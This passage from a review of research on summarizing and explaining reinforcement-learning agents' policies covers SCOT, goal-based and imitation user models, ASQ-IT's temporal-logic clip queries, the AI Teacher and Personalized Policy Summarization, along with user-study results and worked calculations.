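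Brown and Niekum tested SCOT with a simulated learner on 20 random grid worlds. SCOT chose 17 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then picked a wrong action in fewer than 1% of states. An earlier method, designed to shrink the range of possible weights as fast as possible, left the learner wrong in 19% of states because it stopped after about 8 pairs, before the agent's preferences were clear. It also took nearly three hours, while SCOT took about a second.

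SCOT's guarantees assume that the demonstrations contain no errors and that the viewer knows which features matter and how the world works. The first assumption is a problem for someone checking an agent, because the agent may make errors. If a car brakes late because of poor training, a viewer who assumes every action serves a goal may conclude that keeping a distance from other cars isn't one of the car's goals.

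### Viewers who can't spot small differences

Huang, Held and colleagues had already tried this kind of teaching on people in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017), using a simulated self-driving car. The car's reward weighed its distance from another car against acceleration, turning and progress towards its goal. The program could choose from 21,216 situations, and the useful clips showed a second car getting in the way.

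A viewer who reasons exactly crosses off every set of weights for which the car's route is not the very best one. In one of the situations, every other set of weights that the researchers considered led to a slightly different route, so a single clip was enough to identify the true weights. People can't see such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore modelled viewers who keep a set of weights θ in mind as long as its best route is close enough to the one they saw:

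keep θ if d(best route under θ, observed route) ≤ τ

They tried three measures of the distance d: the difference in reward, the physical distance between the routes, and whether the car makes the same manoeuvre in both. In another version, a distant route makes θ less likely by a factor of e^(−λd) but never rules it out.

Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 161. After watching the clips, participants saw six new situations and picked the car's route from four options. They also rated their confidence, which raised their score if they were right and lowered it if they were wrong. The model based on physical distance, with a firm cut-off, led to significantly better scores than exact reasoning, but most of the other versions were hardly any better. The number of clips had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03).

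Even the clips chosen using the best model did not work significantly better than eight random clips. Huang and colleagues looked for the reason and noticed that people did badly when they had seen only one of two opposite manoeuvres. For example, people who had seen the car cut in front of another car, but never slow down and merge behind one, tended to expect it to cut in every time. They did worse on the manoeuvre they hadn't seen than people who had seen neither.

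The researchers then added clips until every manoeuvre appeared at least once. This combination did beat random clips, but only just (p = 0.049, not adjusted for multiple comparisons). Making random clips cover every manoeuvre gave no such improvement over ordinary random clips. A viewer who reasons purely from goals wouldn't need to see each manoeuvre, so Huang and colleagues concluded that inverse reinforcement learning alone doesn't describe how people generalise. They suggested that people may also learn directly what the car does in each type of situation.

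### Viewers who copy from similar situations

The other main candidate for M is imitation learning, in which the viewer predicts that the agent will do whatever it did in similar states, without considering why. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* represents such a viewer with a Gaussian random field, a model that links similar states and uses those links to extend known actions to unseen states. The prediction for each unseen state is an average of its neighbours' values, weighted by similarity.

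Suppose a car can be 10, 20, 30 or 40 metres from a pedestrian, and that each distance resembles only the ones next to it. Braking counts as 1 and carrying on as 0. The summary shows the car braking at 10 metres and carrying on at 40. The value at 20 metres is then the average of 1 and the value at 30, and the value at 30 metres is the average of 0 and the value at 20. The values must therefore be 2/3 at 20 metres and 1/3 at 30. With a cut-off of one half, the viewer expects the car to brake at 20 metres but not at 30.

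Now suppose the car really brakes at 30 metres as well. The program can get this from the policy, so it can try each possible addition to the summary and count the mistakes that remain. Adding the clip at 20 metres raises the value at 30 only to 1/2, which leaves the viewer undecided. Adding the clip at 30 metres raises the value at 20 to 1 and makes every prediction correct, so the program picks that clip. It continues greedily, always adding the example that leaves the fewest mistakes, until it has used up the summary budget.

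This model works even if the agent has no sensible goal, but it depends entirely on what counts as similar. It also gives a viewer little basis for predicting what the agent will do in a situation unlike any of the clips, where someone who understood the agent's goals could still make a good guess.

### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Lage, Lifschitz, Doshi-Velez and Amir, who wrote the 2019 paper, wanted to know how much it matters if a summary assumes the wrong kind of viewer. They made summaries for each user model, using a version of SCOT with a fixed budget for the goal-based ones. Then they had both models reconstruct the agent's policy from both kinds of summary, in three settings:

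- a 9-by-9 grid world with five colours of tile, worth 100, 10, 0, −10 and −100 points;
- a small Pac-Man maze with one food pellet and one ghost;
- a simulator of HIV treatment, in which the agent sees six measurements of a patient's condition and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

When each model was given summaries made for it, the imitation model predicted more actions correctly in the HIV and Pac-Man settings, and the goal-based model predicted more correctly in the grid world, where the imitation model lacked important information about the layout. Each model nearly always did best with its own kind of summary. In Pac-Man, though, the goal-based model did about as well with an imitation summary as with its own. One goal-based HIV summary led the imitation model to predict many of the agent's actions wrongly, yet the treatment policy that model reconstructed achieved nearly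 the same value as the agent's.

The researchers then ran a study with 147 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw one summary, for either the HIV task (with the medical names disguised) or the grid world, and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of the two models on the same nine questions. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the grid world.

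| Task | Summary made for | Imitation model | Goal-based model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV | Goals | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Grid world | Imitation | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Grid world | Goals | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

In the HIV task, people did significantly better with the imitation summary. This fits how they described their reasoning, since 78% said they had looked for similar cases and only one person described anything like inferring a goal. Lage and colleagues suspect that people turn to imitation when a subject is unfamiliar.

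In the grid world, however, the choice of summary made no significant difference, and people's strategies varied. About 27% described inferring the agent's goals, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The 20 people who described inferring goals got 66% of their predictions right, while the 11 who described imitation got 27%. Even among those who inferred goals, the choice of summary made no difference. Some participants used ideas that neither model contains. One thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by colour.

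The HIV result is weaker evidence for matching than it appears. The difference of 0.12 amounts to about one question in nine, and the researchers tested only one summary of each kind. Their nine questions also exaggerated the effect of a mismatch. With the wrong summary, the imitation model's accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.33 on these questions, but only from 0.89 to 0.76 over all unseen states. The summaries also differed in variety, since the imitation summary showed 12 separate cases and the goal-based one showed four runs of three consecutive states. People may simply have benefited from seeing a wider range of patients.

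### Starting from what the viewer already believes

Two people who reason the same way can need different clips if they begin with different expectations. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) illustrates this with a delivery robot that loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing mud. A viewer first sees the robot take two extra steps to avoid some mud. They learn that crossing mud loses at least as many points as two steps, but they may now think the robot would avoid mud however long the detour. The next clip should therefore show the robot driving through mud where avoiding it would take four extra steps. Someone who hadn't seen the detour might conclude from the same clip that crossing mud loses no points.

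Lee and colleagues' method keeps a range of reward weights that the viewer might believe in, works out what the viewer would expect under each, and picks the demonstration that narrows the range most. They tested it on 216 people against an older goal-based method that ignores the viewer's beliefs. With the new method, people gave the best answer more often on hard questions (44% against 37%) but less often on easy ones (83% against 90%), with no significant difference overall. Participants also reported more mental effort with the new method. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected, in which case the clip that is most informative in theory can be a poor one to start with.

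A more recent proposal treats the viewer's beliefs as a full probability distribution over reward functions. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein describe it in "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization", a short paper in the workshop collection *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025). They draw a sample of reward functions that the viewer might currently believe in, R₁ to Rₙ, and score each possible action by

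P(a | s, R*) / average of P(a | s, Rᵢ)

The score is the probability that the agent takes an action under its true reward function, R*, divided by the probability the viewer would assign to that action. If the agent takes an action 90% of the time, the score is 1 when the viewer expects it 90% of the time and 3 when the viewer expects it 30% of the time. The program then plans a demonstration that maximises the total score over several steps, so it favours situations where the agent would surprise the viewer most.

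Earlier Bayesian methods required the right answer to be on a fixed list of candidates. Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS) has the same requirement, and its candidates are policies. The new method needs no list because it samples from all possible rewards. In a toy grid world with three goals, its demonstrations moved a simulated viewer's beliefs closer to the true rewards.

However, a demonstration chosen by this score could consist largely of rare behaviour, unless something else keeps it close to the agent's policy. For example, an action that the agent takes only 5% of the time scores 5 if the viewer expects it 1% of the time, which is higher than the score of either common action above. Choudhury and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people, and the mixed results from the delivery robot are a reason to wait for such a test before relying on surprise.

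### Should people take part in choosing the summary?

All these methods rely on information about the viewer that the designer can only guess. Lage and colleagues concluded that people should help choose the summary. They reasoned that summaries work badly when they assume the wrong kind of viewer, and that no single assumption suits every viewer, even within one task.

The study doesn't establish that involving each user is worthwhile. It would be if people reasoned differently from one another and a summary matched to their reasoning helped them, but neither task showed both. In the HIV task, the matching summary helped, but nearly everyone whose strategy was clear reasoned by imitation. A designer could have learned that from a small pilot study and then given everyone the imitation summary. In the grid world, people did reason differently, but the choice of summary made no difference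 to their accuracy.

Another remedy, requiring no effort from the user, would be a summary that works tolerably well for both kinds of viewer. *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019), an early report on simulations by the same four researchers, examines this idea. In the Pac-Man and HIV settings, some summaries worked much better than others when interpreted with a model they were not made for. No summary did so in the grid world.

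Matching a summary to a person's habits may not even be right. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, taught people the policies of two simulated robots and sorted the participants by how they reasoned. As in the grid world, those who inferred the robot's goals made the best predictions. People who find a task easy may be more likely to reason this way, so the strategy may not have caused their success. But if it did, someone who imitates might gain more from a hint to look for goals than from clips tailored to imitation.

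The best evidence for involving people comes from an experiment on a slightly different question. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) assumed that everyone infers goals, but allowed for different learning speeds. One group watched demonstrations chosen in advance. A second group also took tests and saw the right answer whenever they made a mistake. A third group got all of this plus extra demonstrations and tests chosen to correct each person's errors. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in all three groups, 11 for an easier task and 22 for a harder one.

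Lee and colleagues asked 206 people to predict the agent's route in new situations. They measured regret, the reward lost by following the predicted route instead of the best one. Regret averaged 0.42 for the group that only watched, 0.29 for the group with tests and answers, and 0.24 for the group with tailored teaching. The 43% reduction from only watching to tailored teaching was significant, and most of it came from the harder task. The group with tests and answers did not differ significantly from either of the others.

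So responding to individual viewers can help, at least when a policy is hard to learn. Taking tests is itself a good way to learn, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from better-chosen demonstrations. The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the agent, so asking viewers whether they had understood would not have revealed the difference. The groups had equal numbers of interactions but probably did not put in equal effort, since predicting a whole route takes more work than watching one.

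## What happens when users ask for the clips they want to see?

If users choose the clips themselves, the system doesn't have to predict how they think. Users can look into whatever puzzles them and use each answer to decide what to ask next. But they have to learn a query system and think of something worth asking. Amitai and colleagues designed their query tool, ASQ-IT, to be easy to learn for people with no training in logic.

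### From a request to a clip

Before users make requests, ASQ-IT builds a library by running the agent in a simulator and recording the states it passes through. On the simulated highway, each state is a table of numbers giving the speed and position of the agent's car and of the cars closest to it. In pilot studies, people could not describe the behaviour they wanted in these terms, so an expert writes predicates, short functions that are either true or false in each state. For example, "lane-1" is true when the agent's car is vertically within the top lane on screen, and "behind" is true when another car is ahead of it in the same lane. The expert writes each predicate once, and the program applies it to every recorded state.

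Users choose the predicates from drop-down menus. In the first pilot studies, people could type whatever they liked, but many requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague to search for. Amitai and colleagues then taught people to type their requests using a template, which made them clearer. Menus later removed the typing errors and some of the mental effort.

ASQ-IT translates the menu choices into linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a notation for describing how a sequence of states unfolds. It has four main operators:

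- **X p** (next): p is true in the next state.
- **F p** (eventually): p is true now or in some later state.
- **G p** (always): p is true from now until the end.
- **p U q** (until): p stays true until q becomes true.

Suppose a user wants clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. With ∧ standing for "and", the request is

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ F G lane-4

The first two terms describe the first state of the clip. The last term means that from some point on the car stays in lane 4, so it must be there when the clip ends.

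The program then converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one state at a time and tracks how much of the request has been met. Here it only has to track whether a suitable start has occurred and whether the car is now in lane 4. It reads a recording forwards to the first state where a matching clip could end. A reversed automaton then reads backwards from that state to find where the clip begins. The search continues from the end of the clip, so the program reads each recording at most twice.

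These two invented recordings show how it works:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A: lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Recording A: behind a car? | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Recording B: lane | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Recording B: behind a car? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In recording A, the forward search stops at moment 6, when the car reaches lane 4. The backward search stops at moment 3, the first suitable start it finds, so the clip runs from moment 3 to moment 6. In recording B, the clip runs from moment 2 to moment 5.

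After watching both clips, the user notices that the car in recording A had a clear road when it first changed lanes. To see how it changes lanes in traffic, they add the constraint that "behind" stays constant:

lane-1 ∧ behind ∧ X (behind U lane-4)

From the second state of the clip onwards, the car must now stay behind some vehicle until it reaches lane 4. The search drops recording A, because nothing was ahead of the car at moment 4, and keeps recording B. If the user had chosen "changes" instead of "stays constant", the search would have kept A and dropped B.

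Over ten test queries, ASQ-IT took an average of 1.2 seconds to build the automaton, 0.2 seconds to search and 0.4 seconds to make the videos. The user sees up to four matching clips, picked at random, and can load more if there are any. Amitai and colleagues limited the length of clips because a car that wandered between lanes 1 and 4 for a long time would satisfy the formula without showing what the user wanted to see.

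ASQ-IT needs only a simulator in which to record the agent, so unlike HIGHLIGHTS, it also works for agents that have no Q-values.

### Can people use the menus?

Amitai and colleagues recruited 40 people without specialist knowledge through the recruitment website Prolific, and excluded two who finished suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training and some time to explore the system, participants answered six multiple-choice questions. They matched a video to the query that could have produced it, a written description to a query, or a query to a written description. Each question had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants did significantly better than that on every question, and on four of the six, about 90% answered correctly.

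About 90% of the wrong answers came from people either confusing "behind" with "in front of" or ignoring the constraint on what happens between the start and end of the clip. The second mistake is more serious for anyone inspecting an agent, because a user who misreads the constraint may draw conclusions from clips that don't show what they think they show.

Participants thought the system was effective but gave neutral ratings for its efficiency. They wanted fewer menu options but also wanted to specify speeds, distances and the positions of other cars. Many were interested in critical situations such as obstacles, merging lanes and emergency vehicles, which Amitai and colleagues say are difficult or impossible to express in LTLf.

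The questions tested whether people could recognise the right query among four, which is easier than writing one. They also didn't require anyone to decide what to ask.

### Looking for a hidden fault

In the second study, people had a reason to ask for clips because the agents were faulty. Amitai and colleagues built each agent by joining two driving policies. The first policy drove normally until a trigger event, when the second took over. In one agent, the second policy headed for the top lane. In the other, it tried to hit other cars, and it took over when the agent's car was in lane 2 with another car below it on the screen.

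The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five used a player with 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, sorted by importance. Each participant did three tasks:

1. They picked the first agent's trigger from four options.
2. They watched two clips of the second agent going wrong and suggested what the trigger might be.
3. They used their system to test these ideas and gave a final answer.

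In the first task, ASQ-IT users could request clips of each option. All eight found the right answer, and most described the task as easy. The HIGHLIGHTS users could not choose their clips, which might not show any of the options. They mostly chose the option they had seen most often.

The table shows the results for the second agent. An exact final answer earned 3 points and a partly correct one earned 1. In the second task, people could also earn 2 points if the exact trigger was among several suggestions.

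| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People who suggested the exact trigger at first | 2 | 4 |
| People who gave it as their final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score at first | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average number of queries in the third task | 6.4 | – |
| Average number of clips watched in the third task | 30 | 47 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group made better first guesses than the ASQ-IT group but gave worse final answers. Three of the five rejected the correct trigger in favour of a vaguer one, apparently because they couldn't find clips to test it. One of them said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help, because they needed a way to refute their idea. Six of the eight ASQ-IT users revised their first guesses, and four of those six improved their scores.

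With 13 people, these differences are only suggestive. The scoring exaggerates the decline in the HIGHLIGHTS group, because people who started with 2 points had to settle on one answer and could score only 3, 1 or 0. The task also suited queries, and Amitai and colleagues accept that ASQ-IT may be needless work for someone who wants only a general impression of an agent.

The number of queries ranged from 2 to 12 and did not reliably predict success. One person found the trigger with two queries and eight clips, while another made eight queries and found only part of it. These figures also leave out the time spent learning the system. In a session that Amitai and colleagues describe in detail, the participant spent nine minutes on the tutorial and trying out the menus, then made seven queries in about eight minutes on the third task.

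### What a search of recordings leaves out

The same participant tried to challenge the first agent by asking for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 1, hoping to see it fail on the way. The researcher had to explain that this could not happen, because every clip the search returns satisfies the whole query. If a car attempts this move 100 times and crashes 40 times, the query returns clips only from the other 60 attempts. To see the crashes, the user has to leave the end of the clip open or ask for a crash as the ending. The Frogger menus, for example, include drowning as an ending.

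Like any selection from recordings, a search also can't return behaviour that never occurred in them. Amitai and colleagues noted in a 2023 version of their paper that more recordings allow the tool to retrieve more clips, but rare behaviour requires a lot of them. If something happens in a fraction p of runs, a library of n independent runs contains no example of it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs on average once in 1,000 runs, a library of 500 runs has a 61% chance of containing no example of it. With 3,000 runs, the chance is still 5%.

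When a query returns nothing, the user can't tell whether the agent never behaves that way, the library is too small, or the query was badly worded. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023) address the problem of a small library by running more simulations when a search fails. In one example with three rescue robots, a user asks why two of them don't remove an obstacle before one of them fights a fire alone. The program first looks for this order of events in a model built from recorded runs. If it doesn't find it, it picks recorded states that already match the beginning of the request, favouring those it has sampled least, and restarts the robots from there. After ten such attempts, it searches again. If that search also fails, the program concludes that the robots probably won't follow that plan and explains what prevents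 them. In this example, the fire has to be out before they can remove the obstacle.

In tests by Boggess and colleagues, answering a query took between about two seconds and just over two minutes. The method requires a simulator that can restart from a chosen state, and any "probably" in its answers still depends on how many extra runs the program makes. In a study with 88 people, participants who used the explanations to judge whether another plan was possible got an average of 3.1 out of 4 questions right, against 0.6 with an older method. The answers were useful in this study, but the researchers chose all the queries in advance, so they didn't test whether people would ask the right questions themselves.

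### Asking in ordinary language

Language models may remove the need for menus. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a user types a question about an agent that controls the pumps in a system of four connected water tanks. One language model chooses the explanation tool, and others write and check any code the tool needs and explain the result. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the system matched 96.7% of questions to the right tool. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) also uses a language model to interpret questions about a policy, on the grounds that fixed templates make the exchange too rigid.

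*TalkToAgent* can interpret words that would have defeated ASQ-IT's first pilot version. If a user asks what would happen if the agent were more "conservative", the system makes the pump voltages change more gradually:

new voltage = previous new voltage + α × (agent's voltage − previous new voltage)

Values of α between 0 and 1 give conservative behaviour, and values above 1 give aggressive behaviour. If the agent raises the voltage from 4 to 6, α = 0.5 gives 5. The system then simulates the consequences, so its answer isn't limited to recorded behaviour.

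However, an engineer who asks about conservative control might mean keeping the tanks well below their limits rather than changing the voltage slowly. A language model may choose between such meanings without the user noticing, whereas a menu makes the user choose. Amitai and colleagues considered adding a language model to ASQ-IT, but worried that it would perform worse without the menus' limits on queries. Kim and colleagues explain only particular decisions and leave whole policies to future work, so they don't show whether free-text questions would help people find revealing clips.

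### Combining the two: the AI Teacher

Qian and Unhelkar (2022), in *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, let users ask questions but also show them examples that the system has chosen. Their AI Teacher starts with a list of candidate policies that the user might believe the robot follows, and gives each a probability. Every example changes these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

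new belief in a policy ∝ old belief × probability of the robot's action under that policy

In the main example, a rescue robot puts out fires first, then clears debris, picks up patients and goes to the hospital. A user might think it does the nearest job first, or always fetches the patient first because it looks like an ambulance. Suppose the user gives these two ideas and the true policy a probability of one third each, then sees the robot drive past a nearby patient towards a distant fire. If the probability of this action is 95% under the true policy and 5% under each of the others, the user's belief in the true policy should rise from 33% to about 90%.

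The AI Teacher chooses examples by Monte Carlo tree search. It tests many sequences of examples on the modelled user and picks the one that should leave the user able to predict the robot's action in the most states. Looking several examples ahead helps because an example that seems unhelpful alone may prepare the user for the next one. The examples come in lessons of five consecutive steps.

Users can also set up a situation on screen, by moving the robot or adding and removing things like the fire, and ask what the robot would do. The program gets the answer from the policy itself, so the situation need not appear in any recording. This avoids the gaps in ASQ-IT's library, but the user sees one action at a time instead of a clip of how events unfold. The system also sets quiz questions, though in the experiment it didn't tell people whether their answers were right. (The next section covers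 systems that use people's answers to decide what to show.)

Qian and Unhelkar tested three ways of teaching on 24 people, most of whom had no experience with robots. Each participant learned about three robots, one in each way:

- **System-led**: the system chose all the examples, using an older method by Huang and colleagues.
- **User-led**: the user set up every situation.
- **Combined**: the user decided how to divide the examples between the two.

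People could see up to 25 examples per robot. With the combined approach, someone might see 15 in three lessons and then ask about ten situations of their own. They then took a test with 20 questions about what the robot would do and one about its priorities.

People scored higher with combined teaching than with system-led teaching for all three robots. The largest reported gap was for a robot that sorted waste on a conveyor belt, where people averaged 90% with combined teaching and 68% with system-led teaching. Combined and user-led teaching gave similar results. But the teaching method had no statistically significant effect on how well people predicted the robots' actions (p = 0.17) or ranked their priorities (p = 0.22). Each average for a single robot comes from only eight people.

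The system-led condition also used a different algorithm from the one that chose examples in the combined condition. If combined teaching really is better, the cause could be the users' own questions, the better choice of examples, or both. The similar results for user-led teaching suggest that the questions mattered, but the study can't separate the two causes.

The evidence on preference is clearer. Three quarters of the participants wanted both kinds of example and wanted to decide the balance themselves, and 92% rated the chance to set up their own situations as important. The teaching method also affected how people rated the learning experience, though the effect was only just significant (p = 0.049). One participant said that without custom examples, someone could go through the system's examples "without paying attention". Qian and Unhelkar say in the abstract that interactive teaching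 can reduce the time people need, but they report no measured times. Because everyone had the same number of examples, the results don't show how much effort each method took.

### The questions people don't think to ask

The main objection to relying on queries is that users can't ask about a situation they haven't thought of. Qian and Unhelkar acknowledge that user-led teaching works only if people know what they don't know. The studies of ASQ-IT and the AI Teacher made it easier to know what to ask about than it would be in practice. Unlike someone checking a new driving agent, participants in the ASQ-IT fault study knew that the agent had a fault and that some event triggered it, and for the second agent they had already seen the fault twice.

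People are also more likely to ask questions when something surprises them. In a study for *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), ten people could ask a language model follow-up questions about an agent's actions. They found this helpful when the agent did something unexpected, but not when it acted as they expected. If an agent behaves normally except in one rare situation, users would therefore ask few questions until they happened to see that situation.

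Menus help a little, because they remind users of factors they might have overlooked. The AI Teacher's screen does the same by showing everything the user can change, which may be why people did so well without any examples from the system. But an expert chooses the menu items. If the expert didn't think of wet roads, the user can't ask about them and is less likely to think of them.

Qian and Unhelkar reply to the objection by saying that examples chosen by the system should first give people a general understanding, which they can then refine with their own questions. Amitai and colleagues similarly suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS and moving on to ASQ-IT. Neither study tested this order. In the AI Teacher experiment, people could mix the two kinds of example as they liked.

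Psychologists have tested this with simpler material. MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, asked people to use a television antenna's size and angle to work out which of two channels it receives. One group saw ready-made examples and then designed their own antennas, while another designed antennas first and then saw the examples. Those who started with the examples learned more, designed more informative antennas and spent less time on training. *The Synergy of Passive and Active Learning Modes in Adaptive Perceptual Learning* cites a similar result for learning facts.

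In MacDonald and Frank's experiments, however, people who designed all their own antennas did slightly better still, though they took longer. People who saw the same examples without designing them did worse than those who had designed them. Part of the benefit of asking seems to come from testing one's own idea, which a good set of clips can't replace.

Choosing their own examples helps people less when the results are unreliable. In *Human Active Learning*, Castro, Kalish and colleagues had 33 students learn which alien eggs hatch into snakes and which into birds. Students who chose their own eggs did better than those who saw random ones when the outcomes closely followed the rule. When 40% of the outcomes broke the rule, choosing gave no visible advantage, but eggs chosen by an algorithm still helped. Users might have the same difficulty with an agent whose behaviour varies a lot from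 run to run.

Other research on teaching suggests the opposite. Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur analysed 53 studies with 166 comparisons and found that students learn more if they struggle with a problem before a teacher explains the principles (reported by the World Economic Forum, 2021). For agent summaries, this might mean letting users investigate or make predictions before showing them any selected clips.

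The ASQ-IT fault study gives weak evidence that early examples narrow what people think of asking. All the HIGHLIGHTS users based their ideas about the second agent's trigger on options they had seen in the first task, while three of the eight ASQ-IT users suggested things that nobody had mentioned, such as the car's speed or changing lanes. These new ideas were wrong in this case, and the groups were tiny. But if early examples do have this effect, starting with a summary could make the original problem worse, especially when the summary leaves out the situation that matters.

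## How can a system learn from a user's answers what to show next?

A user's answers can reveal mistakes that the user doesn't know to ask about. For example, a user might wrongly predict that a rescue robot will clear debris before it puts out a fire. Personalized Policy Summarization (PPS), which Qian and colleagues published in 2024, uses such answers to choose which examples to show each user. The designer first has to list the policies a user might believe the robot follows.

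### How PPS estimates what a user believes

As in the AI Teacher, each candidate policy has a probability, and one of the candidates is the robot's real policy. Qian and colleagues tried PPS on two simulated tasks. In the rescue task, the robot puts out a fire, clears debris, drops off a first-aid kit and picks up medicine, in that order, skipping any job that is missing from the map. The candidates are the 24 possible orders of these jobs. In the navigation task, the robot drives to a charging station at the closest odd-numbered door in a room with five doors. The candidates are the 32 sets of doors it might use.

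PPS works in rounds:

1. The program sets one or more short quizzes. Each question shows the robot in some situation, and the user picks the action they expect from a list.
2. After each quiz, the program finds the candidate that best fits the answers and moves its estimate of the user's belief towards that candidate.
3. It also updates its estimate of how likely the user is to understand an example.
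4. It shows a few examples, choosing each one to raise the user's belief in the real policy as much as possible.

The rounds continue until the user's estimated belief in the real policy reaches 1 or, in practice, until the summary budget runs out.

A question tells the program nothing if every candidate would lead to the same answer. The program therefore picks the question that should leave the least uncertainty, measured as entropy. Suppose four candidates are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 2 bits, and the robot can go east or north:

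| Candidates that would go east | Candidates that would go north | Expected uncertainty after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1 | 1.19 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 1 bit |

The program picks a situation that splits the candidates evenly. It then takes the answer into account when it chooses the next question.

Robots that learn what a person wants can choose their questions in a similar way. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a user study of whether people give such a robot more useful answers when it explains the purpose of a question. The robot is learning the person's own preferences, so the answers can't be wrong in the way quiz answers can. In PPS, the robot's policy is fixed, and the program looks for wrong answers to correct.

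PPS assumes that the user answers a whole quiz according to a single candidate policy, but may switch to another in the next quiz. Someone who is 70% sure of one policy would then answer about 70% of quizzes according to it. After each quiz, the program updates the probability bᵢ of each candidate i. It represents its uncertainty about the user's beliefs as a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities, with parameters

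αᵢ = m·bᵢ + 1

The quiz result counts as one new observation, and the old estimate counts as m earlier ones. If the quiz points to candidate z and there are N candidates, the most likely new value is

new bᵢ = (αᵢ − 1 + 1[i = z]) / (α₁ + … + α_N − N + 1) = (m·bᵢ + 1[i = z]) / (m + 1)

where 1[i = z] is 1 for the candidate that the quiz points to and 0 for the others. Qian and colleagues set m to 2 after trying it in simulations, so the new estimate is two thirds of the old one, plus one third for the candidate that the quiz points to.

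In the navigation task, every candidate policy starts with a probability of 1/32, or about 0.03. If three quizzes in a row point to the same policy, its probability rises to 0.35, then 0.57, then 0.71. If a fourth quiz points to a different policy, the first policy's probability falls to 0.48 and the new one's rises to 0.34. The latest quiz always counts for a third of the estimate, however many came before it. This lets the estimate keep up with a user who is learning, but a few careless answers can also change it a lot. A policy also gets the full third even if it fits the answers only slightly better than the others.

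### How PPS picks the next example

Earlier methods assume that the viewer understands every example. PPS allows for the chance that they don't. If p is the probability that the user understands an example, the program expects their belief to become

new belief = p × (belief according to Bayes' rule) + (1 − p) × (old belief)

The value of p starts at 0.5. After each quiz, the program sets it to the share of questions the user has answered correctly so far.

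Suppose the user gives the real policy a probability of 0.2, and each example shows behaviour that fits only that policy. Bayes' rule alone would raise this probability to 1 after the first example. With p at 0.5, each example closes half of the remaining gap to 1, so the probability rises to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9.

A single example often can't rule out every wrong idea. Imagine a user of the rescue robot who thinks there is a 50% chance that it clears debris before it puts out the fire, a 30% chance that it fetches medicine before it delivers the first-aid kit, and a 20% chance that it follows its real order. One possible example shows the robot passing debris on its way to the fire. By Bayes' rule, this would raise belief in the real order from 20% to 40%. Another shows the robot delivering the kit before it fetches the medicine, which would raise it only to 29%. The program picks the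 debris example, and what it picks next depends on p:

| p | Real order | Debris first | Medicine before kit | Next example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% | Kit before medicine |
| 0.5 | 30% | 25% | 45% | Kit before medicine |
| 0.2 | 24% | 40% | 36% | Fire before debris again |

The comprehension estimate shrinks the expected gain from every example in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which single example looks best at a given moment. The program uses the estimate afterwards to decide whether to move on or repeat the point. In this case, it repeats the point if p is below 0.25.

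Quiz scores are a poor measure of comprehension, though. A user may understand everything they have seen and still get questions wrong about situations that no example has covered. The program would then lower p and might repeat things the user already knows.

PPS chooses greedily, without the AI Teacher's search through whole sequences of examples. Qian and colleagues gave up that search so that the program could respond quickly while the user is at the screen.

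### Simulated users

Qian and colleagues first tested PPS on simulated users with known beliefs. Some gave a single policy a probability of 0.7, and others gave two policies 0.35 each. The researchers held these beliefs constant and set 50 quizzes of four questions each. They report that PPS reached an acceptable estimate after about three quizzes, or 12 questions.

The update rule suggests that "acceptable" here can mean identifying which policy a user favours after a few quizzes, but not how firmly they believe in it. If a user gives one policy a probability of 0.7, the average estimate is about 0.50 after three quizzes and 0.64 after six, even if every quiz correctly identifies the policy the user answered from. The average later settles at 0.7, but any single estimate is still typically off by about 0.2 in either direction, because the latest quiz counts for a third of it.

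In another simulation, the robot's policy changed, as it might after a software update, and the simulated user had to learn the new one. The user learned faster from PPS than from a version that asked no questions and assumed a fixed comprehension of 0.75. But the simulated users changed their beliefs by the same formula that PPS uses to predict them. The result shows that PPS works if people learn as it assumes, so the tests with real people are stronger evidence.

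### Can PPS tell what people believe?

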